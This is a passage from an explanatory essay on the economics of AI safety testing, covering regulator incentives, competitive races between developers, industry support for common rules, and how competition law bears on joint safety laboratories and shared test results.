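Their numerical examples show when a less efficient regulator is worth accepting. For a product with a total value of 2 and an expected harm of 1.49, the firm should ideally devote 40% of its resources to investigation, but the best policy does not try to get the firm to investigate. When the expected harm is 1.65, the best policy gets the firm to devote 38%, close to the ideal 43%. At still higher levels of harm, the best policy gets the firm to investigate partly by keeping fines low and underfunding the regulator,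 so that a firm without evidence is likely to face a ban.

When two firms compete for the whole market and anything either one finds becomes public, each investigates even less than a monopolist would. In one example, a monopolist devotes 48% of its resources to investigation. If luck plays little part in who wins, the two competitors devote nothing. If luck matters a lot, each devotes 31%, and the chance that at least one learns about the harm is 52%, slightly higher than with the monopolist. Investigation by a regulator is therefore most needed when the race is close and small differences in performance decide it.

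These results depend on assumptions that fit AI only partly. One is that the regulator can't investigate a product before it reaches the market, and another is that the product does no harm during the investigation. If a released AI model could do serious damage in that time, the case for learning about its risks before release would be much stronger. Figueroa and colleagues also study products that firms can't easily modify, whereas a developer can often repair a model, which gives it another reason to look for faults.

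Figueroa and colleagues find that an approval system can make firms investigate too much, because a firm without evidence earns nothing. This finding is in tension with the case for two-stage approval. The disagreement comes largely from different assumptions about what firms believe. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, the firm and the regulator start with the same view of the likely harm, while Guerreiro and colleagues worry about developers that are too optimistic to investigate.

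### Why firms may ask for common rules

In the example with a risk of 0.37, both firms would vote for a rule that delayed release until they had tested, because each would earn 0.28 instead of 0.26. If the rule bound only one firm, the other would not wait. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a similar point from Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model of the AI race. Firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, so a company can sincerely ask for rules while racing as hard as it can.

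Their model also implies that if one firm can credibly commit to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down too. In the release example, whether this happens depends on the risk. At a risk of 0.40, a firm will wait if its rival is certain to wait, so a promise from one firm is enough to keep both from racing. At 0.37, the same promise would give the rival the first-mover advantage, and only a rule that binds both firms would work.

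Firms might also want rules that weaker competitors can't afford to follow. In Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain, minimum safety standards increase investment in safety, but strict ones reduce profits and could drive the provider of the underlying model out of the market. Tsoy considers everyday errors, such as toxic language or bad legal advice, rather than catastrophes. Still, when a developer leaves the market, the others also lose anything they would have learned from its tests.

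Having fewer developers can help or hurt learning. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more firms make the race riskier, and suggest that governments might limit the number of competitors while giving those that remain more resources. Having fewer firms also makes it less likely that they all leave a test to someone else. But a smaller industry has fewer teams with different ideas about where to look. The model's results also support a policy of creating a publicly supported AI project, which could add a team that has less reason to hide its results.

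### What competition law allows

Many of these arrangements require rivals to cooperate, which competition law restricts. Felstead identifies four concerns in American law: agreements to limit output, to fix prices or to divide up markets, and exchanges of commercially sensitive information. A joint pause in development carries the most legal risk, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Telling a rival about a jailbreak carries less, because it reveals little about prices or plans. Sharing the forum's "capabilities of concern" falls in between, because a developer that reports a dangerous new skill also shows rivals how far it has progressed.

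Felstead argues that the possibility of a legal case may deter laboratories from working together on safety, even if no authority ever brings one. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law permits. Felstead surveys ways to clarify this, including official guidance and new laws modelled on existing ones for information sharing and joint research. These could create safe harbours, forms of cooperation that firms could undertake without fear of prosecution.

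A joint laboratory can make the public safer even if developers use it to test less, as an authority might reasonably worry they would. Suppose two firms in the same market have an identical risk of 0.2, and each tests in private because it expects the other to. An unsafe model then reaches the public about 9% of the time. With a joint laboratory, the firms would run one test instead of two and share the result, and the figure would fall to 5%.

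A second pooled test would reduce the figure to about 1%. The firms wouldn't pay 0.2 for it because it would be worth only 0.075 to them. But if an unsafe release does total harm of 8, the second test would prevent an expected harm of 0.3. An authority could permit the joint laboratory on condition that it runs both tests.

The usual argument against letting rivals share information about their costs assumes that what they know is fixed. Ganuza and Jansen object that a ban can reduce how much the firms learn, so an authority that ignores this may prohibit an exchange that would have benefited consumers. For a shared AI risk, an authority could instead wrongly allow an exchange, because an agreement to share test results but not the cost of testing may reduce testing.

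An intermediary such as the forum could pass on test results while leaving out prices and release dates. Felstead thinks direct links between laboratories would allow closer technical work and binding commitments. But developers that exchange results directly are more likely to learn how close their rivals are to releasing a model, which could encourage them to cut their own testing short.
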